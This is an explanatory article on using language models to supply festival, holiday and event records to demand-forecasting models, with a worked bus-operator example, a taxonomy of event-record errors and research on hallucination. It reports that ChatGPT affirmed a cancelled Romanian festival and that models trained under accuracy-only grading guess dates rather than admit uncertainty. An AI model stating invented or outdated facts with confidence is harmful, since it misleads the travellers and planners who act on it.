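# Reliability of events supplied by language models as inputs to forecasting models

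## How language models supply events to forecasting models

A demand forecast estimates how many passengers, orders, megawatts or gigabytes a system will have to handle at some future time. Most forecasting models use past measurements of the same quantity, which is enough on most days because demand tends to repeat by hour, weekday and season. Festivals, football matches, strikes and movable holidays break the pattern. To allow for them, a forecaster also needs a list of what will happen, where and when.

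Planners have traditionally compiled lists of events for forecasting models by hand. In the last few years, some have instead begun to ask a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write replies to requests. The reply goes into the forecasting model as data, sometimes without anyone reading it first. The quality of the forecast then depends partly on whether the events are real, up to date, and correctly dated and described.

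### Why past numbers miss a festival

A bus operator in Marlhaven, an invented small town on the coast, carries 1,000 passengers on an ordinary day and 1,400 on each of the year's 20 festival days. If the operator uses last year's average as the forecast for every day, it will expect (345 × 1,000 + 20 × 1,400) ÷ 365, or about 1,022 passengers. That is 22 too many on an ordinary day, which hardly matters, but 378 too few on a festival day, which means full buses and queues at the stops. A model that learns weekly patterns does not solve the problem. If all the festivals fall on Saturdays, it will forecast about 1,154 passengers for every Saturday, which is 246 too few on festival Saturdays and 154 too many on the others. Past passenger numbers reflect the effect of festivals, but they don't include next year's festival dates or any sign of a first-ever strike.

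The same weakness appears in real data. Rodrigues, Markou and Pereira (2018) point out in *Combining time-series and textual data for taxi demand prediction in event areas* that models of habitual travel can work well in residential neighbourhoods but fail in districts with frequent concerts, matches and protests. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) forecast the Chinese travel company Trip.com's daily ticket sales on one domestic air route across the Spring Festival, a holiday that follows the lunar calendar. TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model that received only past sales, carried the pre-holiday level through the nine-day holiday, but sales collapsed and its forecasts missed by 262.76% on average. A language-model system that looked up the holiday and reused the shape of the previous year's slump missed by 32.84%.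 Low sales in the denominator inflate these percentages, but the language-model system's average error in tickets was also 88% lower than TimesFM's. Prophet, an older forecasting program that did receive holiday information, still missed by 155.95% because it applied a fairly uniform holiday effect to an unusually deep trough. The forecaster therefore needs some idea of the size of the effect as well as a correct date.

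The older method is to enter events into a calendar by hand. Montreal's public transport operator kept such a calendar for 2015 to 2017. Toqué, Côme and colleagues (2020) used it in *Forecasting of the Montreal Subway Smart Card Entry Logs with Event Data* to forecast the number of people entering each of the city's 68 metro stations per quarter of an hour, up to a year ahead. Each entry gave the nearest station, a start time, a short description and, in about 80% of cases, an end time. The descriptions followed no fixed pattern, so the same event could appear under different wordings, and the researchers sorted the events into ten categories themselves.

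They trained their models on data from 2015 and 2016 and tested them on data from 2017. Their best model already used the weekday, the month and the holidays. At the 17 stations that hosted events in the test year, adding the event calendar cut its root mean square error during event periods by about 19%, from 153.34 to 124.72 passengers per quarter-hour. This measure gives large misses extra weight. In periods without events, the error fell only slightly, from 50.71 to 48.83. When a hockey game brought a late rush to Lucien-L'Allier station on 18 January 2017, the forecast without event data missed the rush entirely, while the forecast with it got the peak about right.

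Such calendars take work to compile, and someone has to hear about each event first. Rodrigues and colleagues note that cities have established procedures for a World Cup or an Olympic Games, but that manual planning does not scale to the many small and medium-sized events of an ordinary week. Marlhaven's festivals are all small. Language models now supply events of this kind to forecasting models.

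### From question to forecast

In December 2026 the Marlhaven operator asks a language model to list every festival day in the town in 2027, with one entry per day. A program will read the reply, so the operator asks for it in JSON, a plain-text format that writes data as named fields with values. The request includes a schema, a fixed list of the fields and data types that the answer must follow. Such instructions can be strict. A prompt in *TimeOmni-o1* (2026), a system that pairs language models with forecasting models, requires exactly one JSON object with no extra or missing fields and no prose before or after it.

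One entry in the reply looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Marlhaven Herring Fair",
  "occurrence_date": "2027-06-12",
  "place": "Old Harbour, Marlhaven",
  "category": "festival",
  "expected_size": 2500,
  "announcement_date": "2026-10-19"
}
```

This is an event record, a structured entry describing a real-world event. The expected size is the number of people expected to visit the fair, most of whom will not come by bus. The occurrence date is the day the event takes place, and it determines which day's forecast should rise. The announcement date is the day information about the event first appeared, and it determines whether a forecast made on a given day could have used the event.

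Neither date gives the hours or days over which demand changes, a point *ElecLoad* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) stresses for electricity. Its example is 23 June 2026, when England played a World Cup match during a heatwave in the United Kingdom. Viewers ran fans and air conditioners throughout the match, but according to press estimates, the additional demand from the match itself came at half-time and after the final whistle.

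Most forecasting models cannot take a record like the one above as input, so a program turns it into a numerical feature with one value per day. The simplest feature is 1 on a festival day and 0 on any other. According to *Holidays and Events*, the manual page for LinkedIn's open-source forecasting library, the user supplies a two-column table of dates and labels, which the library converts into this kind of feature. By default, the library also estimates separate effects for the two days before and after each holiday. Other features are more detailed. In *Enhancing Ride-Hailing Forecasting at DiDi with Multi-View Geospatial Representation Learning* (2026), each future time step has one code for the type of public holiday and another for special events such as concerts and national examinations. *Event-aware analysis of cross-city visitor flows using large language models* (2025) includes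 the number of days to the nearest holiday.

Even a good event calendar does not help a forecasting model that cannot learn from it. The Montreal researchers marked the start, end and duration of events in each quarter-hour, for 29 stations and ten categories, which increased the input for a single day from 24 numbers to 91,896. Their best model, a random forest (an average over many decision trees), handled the larger input. But their neural network's overall error on the test year rose from 43.83 to 63.57 when it received the full event data. Toqué and colleagues attribute this increase to too few training examples.

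The model at the end of the chain is the downstream predictor, the forecasting model that receives event records as input, usually in this numerical form. For Marlhaven it can be a single line:

forecast = 1,000 + 400 × festival

where "festival" is the 0-or-1 feature. For 12 June 2027 the feature is 1, the forecast is 1,400 passengers, and the operator puts on extra buses. Had the Herring Fair been missing from the list, the forecast would have been 1,000.

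The predictor estimates the 400 by comparing past festival days with other days, so it also needs the dates of past festivals. LinkedIn's manual accordingly requires event dates for both the training period and the period ahead. The predictor therefore uses the operator's list twice, first to estimate a festival's effect and then to apply that estimate to next year. Zhu's method in *Lift Out, Kick In* (2026) is built on these two uses. It estimates how much past events raised or lowered the series, removes those effects so that the forecasting model receives only ordinary demand, and then adds the same kind of effect back on the dates of known future events.

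Google Cloud's *Use custom holidays in an ARIMA_PLUS time-series forecasting model* shows how short the list of events can be. It forecasts daily visits to the Wikipedia article on Google I/O, a developer conference held on different dates each May. A model with several years of visits and the standard American holidays misses the yearly spike. The tutorial then adds five dates, one for each year from 2017 to 2022 except 2020, when the organisers cancelled the conference, and the model predicts the 2022 spike. A language model supplying these dates would have to give the correct one for each year and leave out 2020.

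Some systems pass the event as text, rather than as a numerical feature, to a language model that writes the forecast itself. *Exploring Large Language Models for Human Mobility Prediction under Public Events* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, which forecasts taxi trips around the Barclays Center, an arena in New York. The arithmetic in such a system is harder to inspect, but the forecast still depends on the event being correct.

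### Where the model gets its events

The same record can reach the forecasting model in several ways, which differ in what the language model's input contains when it writes a date.

A language model given only the question answers from parametric memory, which is what it can state from its trained weights (the numbers adjusted in training) without reading any source. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that recall is fast because it needs no call to an outside database. Updating this memory can take a lot of computation, because new facts may require retraining the whole model. Every model also has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. If the cutoff is in spring 2026 and a town council publishes its 2027 festival programme that October, the programme cannot be in the model's memory.

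Published forecasting systems that rely only on a language model's recall for their events are hard to find. The nearest example is a 2024 World AI Cannes Festival talk about Amadeus's airline software, *Application of Generative AI in demand forecasting for Airline Revenue Management*, which proposed using knowledge from pretrained language models in demand forecasts. More often, recall supplements information from another source. Liang and colleagues took the time and venue of each event from online listings and relied on the model to recognise that "WALK THE MOON" is a rock band, or that a title with two team names means a basketball game. Even so, they list outdated knowledge among the limitations of their approach. Relying on recall alone is probably more common than the published systems suggest, since a programmer who calls a language model without giving it a search tool gets recall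 by default.

With web search, the model queries a search engine and reads the results before it answers, so it can find events announced after its training cutoff. *TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for forecasting systems from Google and the University of Kentucky, uses a search agent of this kind. In the prompt, which *STRIDE* (2026) reuses and prints, the agent receives a location hint, a recent period and a future period, and must search for "time-specific external events" such as public holidays, storms, sporting events and conferences. It must return only the most significant ones, as a numbered list of names and dates, or the single word "None". Several projects, including *World2TS* (2026), *LEAF* (2026) and *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026), add a separate step to check events before they are used.

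A company can also give the model a database that the company already trusts. In the Trip.com system, a holiday lookup tool supplies the dates, and the language model infers how they should change the forecast. Each proposed revision states the period affected, the expected direction of the change, the evidence and a level of confidence, and may also include the size of the change. *EventCast* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that ByteDance has had a system of this type in production since March 2025, which reads the company's own records of sales campaigns and holidays. The dates in such systems are as accurate as the database. The model can still misread an entry or misjudge its effect, but it has much less opportunity to invent one.

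The remaining source is text that people wrote for other purposes. CausalMob, described in the survey *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), uses a language model to convert news articles into structured descriptions of events, with scores for qualities such as danger, public interest and impact on transport. *From News to Forecast* (2024) is an earlier attempt to use news in forecasts. In *Can LLMs Forecast Internet Traffic from Social Media?* (2025), Langlet, Burocchi and colleagues extract upcoming events from Reddit discussions. *SeMob* (2025) combines sources, with one agent reading an official venue calendar and another reading tweets.

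The Marlhaven operator has fewer options than Trip.com or ByteDance. National holiday tables do not include the Herring Fair, the town has no arena with a published calendar, and a few dozen posts a year about the harbour contain little information to extract. The remaining options are the model's memory and web search. Both will return a list in the required format, but a model using memory alone can supply a date for the fair without having read the council's programme.

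## The ways an event record can be wrong

The record for Marlhaven's Herring Fair has six fields, and a language model can get any of them wrong. A record that matches the council's programme in every field becomes wrong if the council later cancels the fair. The model may also list a festival that Marlhaven has never held, or leave out one that will fill the buses. The operator would have to handle each error differently, so each needs its own name.

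### What has to be true

A record is correct, and fit for use in a particular forecast, when all of these conditions hold:

- The event exists, meaning that someone has planned it or is holding it.
- It falls on the stated date.
- It is in the stated place.
- Its labels are right, including its category, expected size and expected effect on demand.
- It is still going ahead.
- The information was available when the forecaster made the forecast.

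Suppose the council's programme puts the fair at the Old Harbour on Saturday 12 June 2027. A fabricated event is one the model lists although nobody has ever held or planned it, such as a Marlhaven Lantern Parade. A stale event is a record that was once true, or once described a real plan, but is now out of date because the event was cancelled or postponed or because a year has passed. The fair's record would become stale if the council cancelled the fair in March. A misdated event is a real event on the wrong date, such as the fair on 19 June. A mislabelled event is real and has the right date, but its place, category, size or expected effect is wrong. For example, a record might give the fair 25,000 visitors instead of 2,500. Another might put a bus drivers' strike in the category "public gathering", which could raise a forecast that ought to fall.

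A missed event is a real, relevant event that the model did not list. It has no record to test against the conditions, so an operator who checks the model's answer line by line will not find it.

Look-ahead leakage violates the availability condition. It occurs when a test of past forecasts uses information that was not yet available at the forecast date, which can happen even when the record is entirely true.

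Some records fail several conditions. To avoid counting them more than once, a checker can test the conditions in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. The checker asks first whether a matching event exists or ever existed, then whether later developments have made the record out of date, then whether the date is right, and finally whether the other fields are right. Leakage needs a separate check because it can affect a record that passes all of these.

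Deciding whether a record matches a real event takes some judgement. A "Marlhaven Seafood Weekend" on 12 and 13 June is probably the Herring Fair with an inexact name and an extra day. Someone who knows the town could recognise it, but would find no real event that corresponds to the Lantern Parade.

These definitions classify a record by how it compares with the world, regardless of how the model produced it. If a model guesses that the fair is on 12 June and is right, the record is correct. A model can also copy a source accurately and still produce a fabricated event, because the source may be false. *The rise of fake days out*, a podcast from the British consumer organisation Which?, describes social media posts that promote invented attractions, such as a hot-air balloon festival in a national park. One AI-made video persuaded an elderly couple on holiday in Thailand to travel more than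 200 miles to a cable car that does not exist. A model with web search could turn a post like that into an event record.

### The Jurilovca festival

In September 2026 several hundred people travelled to Jurilovca, a Romanian village near the Danube Delta, for a festival that was not taking place. The festival celebrates the fish soup of the Lipovan community. According to Népszava's *Bekamuzott a ChatGPT egy halászléfesztivált Dobrudzsában, tömegek utaztak oda hiába* (2026), it began in 2009 with about 200 people, and by 2023 the cooks were making 50,000 portions. Agerpres, the national news agency, mentioned in June 2026 in *In Danube Delta, tourism meets debate* that the village had suspended the festival in 2025 for lack of money. Nobody organised it in 2026 either.

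Travel agencies advertised the festival anyway. Their posters circulated on social media from early summer, some with dates in late August and others in early or mid-September. The mayor, Eugen Ion, wrote on Facebook that the town hall organises the festival and that no agency had called to ask whether it was on (Brumă, 2026, *Peste 10 autocare pline turiști au ajuns la un festival*). The town hall asked the agencies to withdraw the trips, according to Sîrbu (2026), in *Sute de turiști, induși în eroare de AI*. Some apologised, others dropped the trips without explanation, and a few insisted, citing the internet, that the festival was taking place. The town hall did not notice some other offers.

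Coaches began arriving early in the morning on the first weekend of September, and more coaches and private cars came throughout the day. When the town hall asked visitors where they had heard about the festival, some said social media and others said ChatGPT. The town hall then asked ChatGPT, which answered that the festival was taking place that weekend, on 4 and 5 September, which were a Friday and a Saturday.

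Ion blamed both the agencies and the chatbot, and he called the use of the festival's name to sell trips a deception. Antena 3 CNN's *Sute de turiști s-au dus în weekend la un festival* (2026) reports that a false story appeared on social media first and ChatGPT later confirmed it. Népszava wrote that the agencies' advertising had probably misled ChatGPT, and PCWPlus.hu's *Rengeteg turista jelent meg egy, a ChatGPT által meghirdetett halfesztiválon* presents this as fact. The guess is reasonable, since the posters had been online for months and some gave early September as the date. But the town hall's test showed only what ChatGPT answered, and a model could have produced much the same reply from training data about earlier festivals.

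Accounts of the crowd's size differ. *Sute de oameni au ajuns în Jurilovca pentru un festival* (Sîrbu and Tescan, 2026) reports hundreds of people and more than ten coaches. Digi24's *Primarul din Jurilovca explică ce a făcut când s-a trezit cu turiștii* (2026) gives 10 to 15 coaches, plus private cars. The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, has a summary labelled as AI-generated that gives "thousands" and blames "other AI systems" besides ChatGPT. Fifteen coaches with 50 seats each would bring 750 people, so a crowd of thousands would have needed many cars. Hundreds is the better-supported figure, and the OECD's summary is probably a small example of a mislabelled event, with the right place but the wrong crowd size.

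It is unclear whether ChatGPT's festival was fabricated or stale, and the press split on much the same question. Antena 3 CNN's headline refers to a festival that does not exist, while ZIUA de Constanta's *Val de turiști păcăliți de agențiile de turism și de Inteligența Artificială* (2026) refers to a cancelled one. Neither description quite fits, because the festival had existed for years but there seems to have been no plan to hold it in 2026. Ion argued that there was no festival because the town hall had never announced one. Adevărul's *Peste 10 autocare cu turiști au ajuns la Jurilovca pentru un festival* (2026) instead reports that the local administration had announced that the event would not take place.

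Under the definitions above, the record is stale, because an event with the same name had taken place in the same village in an earlier year. It could also fairly be called fabricated, since it described the 2026 festival in particular, which was never even planned. But "stale" is the more useful label because it shows checkers that they need to ask about 2026. Those who ask only whether Jurilovca has a fish-soup festival will find press reports, photographs from 2023 and a real organiser, and will pass the record.

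When a language model has invented something outright, it is enough to check whether the thing ever existed, without asking when. The AI Incident Database (2026) describes two tourists in Peru who relied on AI-generated travel information about a "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which never existed. One of them had paid nearly $160 to reach a rural road near the town of Mollepata. In Tasmania, a tourism website published an AI-written article about Weldborough Hot Springs, which never existed either, and hundreds of people went to look for them, according to Ynetnews' *Tourists traveled to paradise hot springs in Tasmania*.

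Evidence that an annual event will not take place can be easy or hard to find. On 18 August 2025, Jonestown, Texas, posted a notice on its website that its street fair would not take place that year and that it hoped to hold the fair again the next year (City of Jonestown, *City Events*, 2025). A search for a cancellation would have found it. A forecaster looking into Jurilovca in June 2026 could have read in Agerpres that the village had suspended the previous year's festival, which suggests that the 2026 festival might not take place either but does not establish it. The absence of a cancellation notice is therefore weak evidence that a recurring festival is going ahead. The checker needs an announcement that the festival will take place in the year in question, preferably from the organiser.

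An event record can wrongly name the local council as the organiser. After an announcement that the Vintage by the Sea festival would not go ahead, Lancaster City Council's leader described the council as just one of the festival's funders in the council's *Statement on Vintage by the Sea 2025*.

Real visitors came to Jurilovca, which further complicates the case. Digi24 reports that they stayed in the village, although PCWPlus.hu reports that they all went home hungry. A local bus operator who had believed ChatGPT and put on extra buses would have found some extra passengers. The record was still wrong. People came because they believed in the festival, and the few hundred who came were far fewer than 50,000 portions of soup would suggest.

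### Cases on the border

A record of a postponed match can fit the definitions of both "stale" and "misdated". Marlhaven's football club is due to play at home on Saturday 13 March 2027, but on 10 March the league moves the match to Tuesday 6 April because the pitch is waterlogged. A record dated 13 March is better called stale, because its date was right until 10 March. It still matches the original fixture list, so an operator needs a later notice to find the change. "Misdated" can then be kept for dates that were never official. The postponement also leaves 6 April without a record, so the match is a missed event on that day until someone adds it.

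A record is mislabelled if it gives a real event and date but the wrong place. For example, Northern Ireland has a public holiday on 12 July that the rest of the United Kingdom does not share, so if Marlhaven were in England, a record of a public holiday there on that date would be mislabelled. A record that gives the place as "United Kingdom" is harder to judge. It is true in a sense, since Northern Ireland is part of the country, but a program would apply the holiday to every town in the United Kingdom, so the record is still mislabelled for the bus operator.

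The same fault can arise later, even when the language model's record is correct. If a program copies a record for Northern Ireland into a table with columns only for dates and labels, like the one for LinkedIn's library, the record loses its location, and someone then has to make sure that it is used only for the Northern Irish series.

Common sense suggests that a language model reading a news article may confuse the date of an event with the date it was announced. Suppose the local paper reports on 19 October 2026 that the Herring Fair will return "on the second Saturday in June". The only complete date on the page is the date of the article. If the model puts that date in the occurrence date field, the fair is misdated by nearly eight months, and the forecast rises on an ordinary Monday in autumn. Relative dates can also be misread. Agerpres wrote that Jurilovca had suspended its festival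 "last year", and a reader must know that the article is from 2026 to work out that this means 2025.

The opposite mistake is to enter the fair's opening date, 12 June 2027, as its announcement date. According to the record, nobody then knew about the fair until the day it opened. A program that uses only events announced by the time of each forecast would leave the fair out of every forecast made before that day, although the operator had known about it since October.

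The last of these cases is one event under two names. Agerpres calls the Jurilovca event the Fish Borscht Festival, the OECD entry lists it as the Borșului Lipovenesc Festival, and the Hungarian press calls it a *halászléfesztivál*. A program that compares names letter by letter would count three festivals. In Marlhaven, the model might list both the Herring Fair and an "Old Harbour Fish Festival" on 12 June. Each record could pass every condition, because the fault is in the list as a whole. Merging the two records fixes this. A duplicate leaves a 0-or-1 feature at 1 but raises a count of events to 2, so its effect on the forecast depends on which feature is used.

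### Information from after the forecast date

Forecasters usually test a method by choosing a past date, giving the model what was known then, and comparing its forecast with what happened. An event list can spoil such a test if it is more accurate than what was known on that date.

WAMC's *Burlington, Vermont's Festival of Fools cancelled this year* (2025) reports that on 7 February 2025 the organisers of the Festival of Fools, a two-day summer event, announced that year's cancellation. Suppose a forecaster later wants to test how well a model would have predicted that summer's demand on 1 February. A list of events compiled after the summer correctly omits the festival, but on 1 February the public had not heard of the cancellation, and a planner would reasonably have expected the festival to go ahead. A fair test has to include the festival, even though that record was about to become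 out of date. Leaving it out gives the model information that no planner had and makes the method look better than it was.

The cancellation affected only one year. The organisers planned to bring the festival back in 2026, according to the local newspaper Seven Days. A program that in February 2025 deleted every future Festival of Fools from its records would have correctly removed the cancelled festival, but it would also have removed the one planned for 2026.

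Whether an event record is wrong also depends on what the list is for. A list of past Google I/O conferences should leave out the cancelled 2020 event when the model is estimating how much the conferences raised traffic. In a test with a forecast date before the cancellation, leaving it out would be look-ahead leakage.

Giving each record a single announcement date does not always prevent the problem, because different fields can become public at different times. The Marlhaven council might announce the date of its 2025 fair the autumn before, but publish the attendance only after the fair. If a language model fills in the expected size from that later report, a test can legitimately use the date but not the size. Live forecasts avoid this error because the later report does not exist yet.

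### What a single error rate hides

Each kind of error in an event record requires a different check. People often call any false statement by a language model a hallucination, so a planner can't tell from the hallucination rates that developers report which checks to make.

| Kind of error | Condition that fails | Question that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated event | The event exists | Has anyone ever held or planned such an event? |
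| Stale event | It is still going ahead | What is the organiser's latest word on this year's event? |
| Misdated event | The date is right | Which date does the organiser give for the event itself? |
| Mislabelled event | The place and labels are right | Do the place, category, size and expected effect agree with a reliable source? |
| Missed event | None, because there is no record | Which events appear in an independent calendar but not in this list? |
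| Look-ahead leakage | The information was available | When did each field first become public? |

A measure of hallucination may also check a model's answer against the text the model read rather than against the facts. If ChatGPT took its answer about Jurilovca from an agency's poster, the answer would pass such a test even if the poster was wrong.

Even when records are checked against what actually happened, two lists with the same error rate can need different repairs. Suppose Marlhaven has 20 festival days and two models each return 20 records. The first model's list has 16 correct records and four fabricated events. The second's has 16 correct records and four real festivals with the wrong dates. Both lists have an error rate of 20%. The operator can complete the second list by correcting four dates, but after deleting the fabricated events from the first, the operator still has to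 find the four missing festival days.

A third model returns only five records, all correct. Its error rate is zero, but it has missed 15 of the 20 festival days. Precision is the share of listed events that are right, and recall is the share of real events that are listed. The third model has a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. The model with four wrong dates has a recall of 80% if a festival counts as listed only when its date is right, and 100% if the name is enough, so anyone who publishes a recall figure has to state which rule they used.

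## Why models invent and misdate local events from memory

Suppose the Marlhaven operator's model has no search tool. It returns 20 festival days for 2027, including the Herring Fair on the correct date, a real regatta a week late and a Lantern Parade that nobody has ever held. The model produced all three records the same way, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, which can result in a wrong date or an invented event. Such errors are especially likely for local events, partly because little text about them exists.

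### Facts that appear only once

Millions of documents give the date of Christmas, but the date of the Herring Fair may appear on a single council page, and many similar fairs may not appear in a model's training data at all. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of rarity to derive a minimum error rate for a model. The theorem extends an earlier result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala).

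The argument starts from Alan Turing's method for estimating the chance of meeting something new. Suppose a model has learned from a random collection of 100 festival notices, 30 of which concern festivals that no other notice mentions. If someone removes one notice at random, there is a 30% chance that the remaining 99 contain nothing about its festival. The next notice from the same source will therefore concern a festival missing from the collection about 30% of the time. The model can only guess the date of such a festival, and 364 of the 365 possible days are wrong. If it always gives a date, about 30% of its answers will be false.

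Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as an example. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. They call the share of facts that appear exactly once the singleton rate. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls this the "monofact rate". The errors fall mainly on facts the model has never seen, and the singleton rate estimates how many of those there are.

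The full formula subtracts three corrections from the singleton rate:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − d

Here s is the singleton rate, w is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, d, measures miscalibration, which is roughly the difference between how often answers to which the model assigns a fairly high probability appear in its output and how often they appear in the training text. The inequality holds with a probability of at least 99%.

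With s = 0.30, w = 364, N = 100 million and d = 0, the model must be wrong at least 0.300 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.280, or 28%, of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, which is larger than s, so the formula gives no positive minimum error rate. The formula therefore describes errors averaged over a very large body of facts and cannot predict how many of Marlhaven's 20 festival days a model will get wrong.

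The proof relates writing to an easier task, sorting true statements from false ones. Any language model can be used for sorting by counting a statement as true when the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting. For festivals missing from the training data, the model sorts half the statements incorrectly, as random guessing would, so nearly everything it writes about those festivals can be wrong.

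### Does the argument apply to festivals?

The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. Birthdays fit this quite well, but festivals tend to fall on summer weekends. If a festival could plausibly fall on any of ten Saturdays, w drops from 364 to 9, and the guaranteed error rate in the example falls from 28% to about 6%. The error rate of a model that guesses would fall much less. Choosing blindly among ten Saturdays, it would still be wrong nine times out of ten about festivals it had never seen, or about 27% of the time overall.

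Another assumption is that people ask the same kinds of questions that the training data answers. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when this assumption fails. It fails for next year's festivals, because most of their dates are not in any document when training ends.

*Innovation* (2026) notes that the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala is limited because it has no separate notion of truth. The framework counts a statement as a fact if it could occur in the type of document that the training data came from, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates when it correctly names a fair that Wikipedia omits. The 2025 theorem defines errors separately, but it assumes that the training data contains none. Real event listings do contain errors, which should raise a model's error rate.

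The theorem's most important limit is that it covers only models straight after pretraining. At that stage d is usually small, because a model trained to imitate text gives dates about as often as the text does. Later training can make d larger. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question about unfamiliar festivals would make no errors about them, and its d would be large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can decline to answer when uncertain.

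### Why models rarely leave the date blank

Kalai and colleagues think models keep guessing because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a test asks for 20 festival dates, and a model can recall 12 reliably and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other eight correctly. On average, guessing those eight instead of leaving them blank raises its score from 12 to 14 and produces six false dates. Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave at most partial credit.

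A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), gives a real example using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but it scored slightly lower on accuracy.

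The arithmetic is sound, but it does not prove that grading is the main reason models guess. Models competing on the same leaderboards behave quite differently. The website Live in the Future reports results for spring 2026 models on AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Because 57% and 86% add up to more than 100%, the second figure is presumably the share of wrong answers among the questions GPT-5.5 did not get right. If so, it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions. Newer models have come out since, but the wide spread suggests that developers' own choices matter as well as the leaderboards.

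Telling a model how errors are penalized helps somewhat. The *Nature* study added scoring rules to the SimpleQA questions and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered fewer questions when the penalty for errors was higher. But under rules equivalent to losing three points for each wrong answer, all four scored below zero, which is worse than answering nothing and means that fewer than three-quarters of their answers were correct. If the Marlhaven operator adds "leave out any festival you are unsure about" to the request, the list will probably contain fewer false records but may still contain some.

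### How much models remember about obscure places

*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models recall news events from different countries. The events come from Wikipedia pages that each summarise a year in one country or in the world. The pages cover 22 countries and run from 2015 to April 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, turned the news articles cited on those pages into more than 23,000 questions and answers, including translations. Nine other models answered the questions from memory, and DeepSeek-V3 marked their answers. Its marks agreed with a human's on 88.5% of a sample of 200 answers.

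Models did at least 20 percentage points worse on 12 of the countries than on the United States. The gap reached 41 points for countries such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. Differences in training cutoffs do not explain this, because nine countries still had gaps of at least 20 points when the researchers counted only events before 2023. For those earlier events, the models' average accuracy rose with the size of a country's economy (a rank correlation of 0.73) but was only weakly correlated with its population (0.15). A likely reason is that richer countries produce more of the text that models learn from. The results for some countries are based on few questions, with only 59 in English for Papua New Guinea.

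TiEBe covers only events notable enough for a national or world summary of the year, and DeepSeek-V3 was instructed to avoid overly specific questions, so the benchmark does not test events like village festivals. Marlhaven may be in a country that models recall well and still appear in almost none of the text about that country. The gap in recall between a capital and a small town probably resembles the gap between rich and poor countries, but TiEBe does not compare capitals with small towns.

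A model may get a rare fact wrong because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but fails to recall it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested storage by giving the model the original passage up to just before the answer and checking whether it could supply the answer. They tested recall by asking four ordinary questions about each fact, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse.

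The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without first writing out their reasoning. Rarity affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited fifth, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited.

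When reasoning-trained models were allowed to reason before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Reasoning helped much less with facts they had not stored. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall of rare facts by about 20 points and of popular ones by about 11. An operator who relies on a model's memory should therefore leave reasoning on.

These results partly replace the older explanation that models do not learn rare facts, but they probably do not apply to the Herring Fair. Even the least visited pages in the study were on Wikipedia, and most village fairs have no Wikipedia page. Calderon and colleagues also chose only facts that do not change over time, which excludes the date of next year's fair.

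### The same festival in another year

The Herring Fair takes place on the second Saturday in June, which was 14 June in 2025 and 13 June in 2026. A model that has learned this rule can work out that the 2027 fair should fall on 12 June without having seen the programme. That record will be correct if the council keeps to the rule, but stale if it has abandoned the fair. A model that has only learned "a Saturday in mid-June" might misdate the fair to 19 June, and one that reuses the 2025 date will misdate it to 14 June, which is a Monday in 2027.

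Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how the year in a question changes the answer. For example, the correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is "Real Madrid", but for 2020 it is "Juventus". They ran pairs of questions like this through four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, then copied the model's internal state at the end of the person's name from one run into the other. The answer for the copied year became more likely, the answer for the original year became less likely, and answers for other years hardly changed. The year had therefore already altered how the model represented the person. They also found that the year affects the point where the model writes its answer directly, by a second route.

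In these cases, the year helps the model choose between stored answers. The study used the years 2010 to 2020 and included only questions that the models answered correctly, so it does not show what a model does when it has stored nothing for the year asked about. For a festival in 2027, a model probably uses what it has learned about the festival in other years.

Models sometimes give too little weight to the year in a question, even for past events. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, asked a small model, Mistral-7B, who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992. It correctly answered Nawaz Sharif, but it gave the same answer for 1970, 1995 and 2010. In a larger test with questions from a newspaper archive, GPT-4 gave the expected answer 43.1% of the time. When the researchers moved the year in each question by one, it still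 gave the old answer 13.3% of the time. Some of those answers may have been true in both years, but others were probably carried over from the original year.

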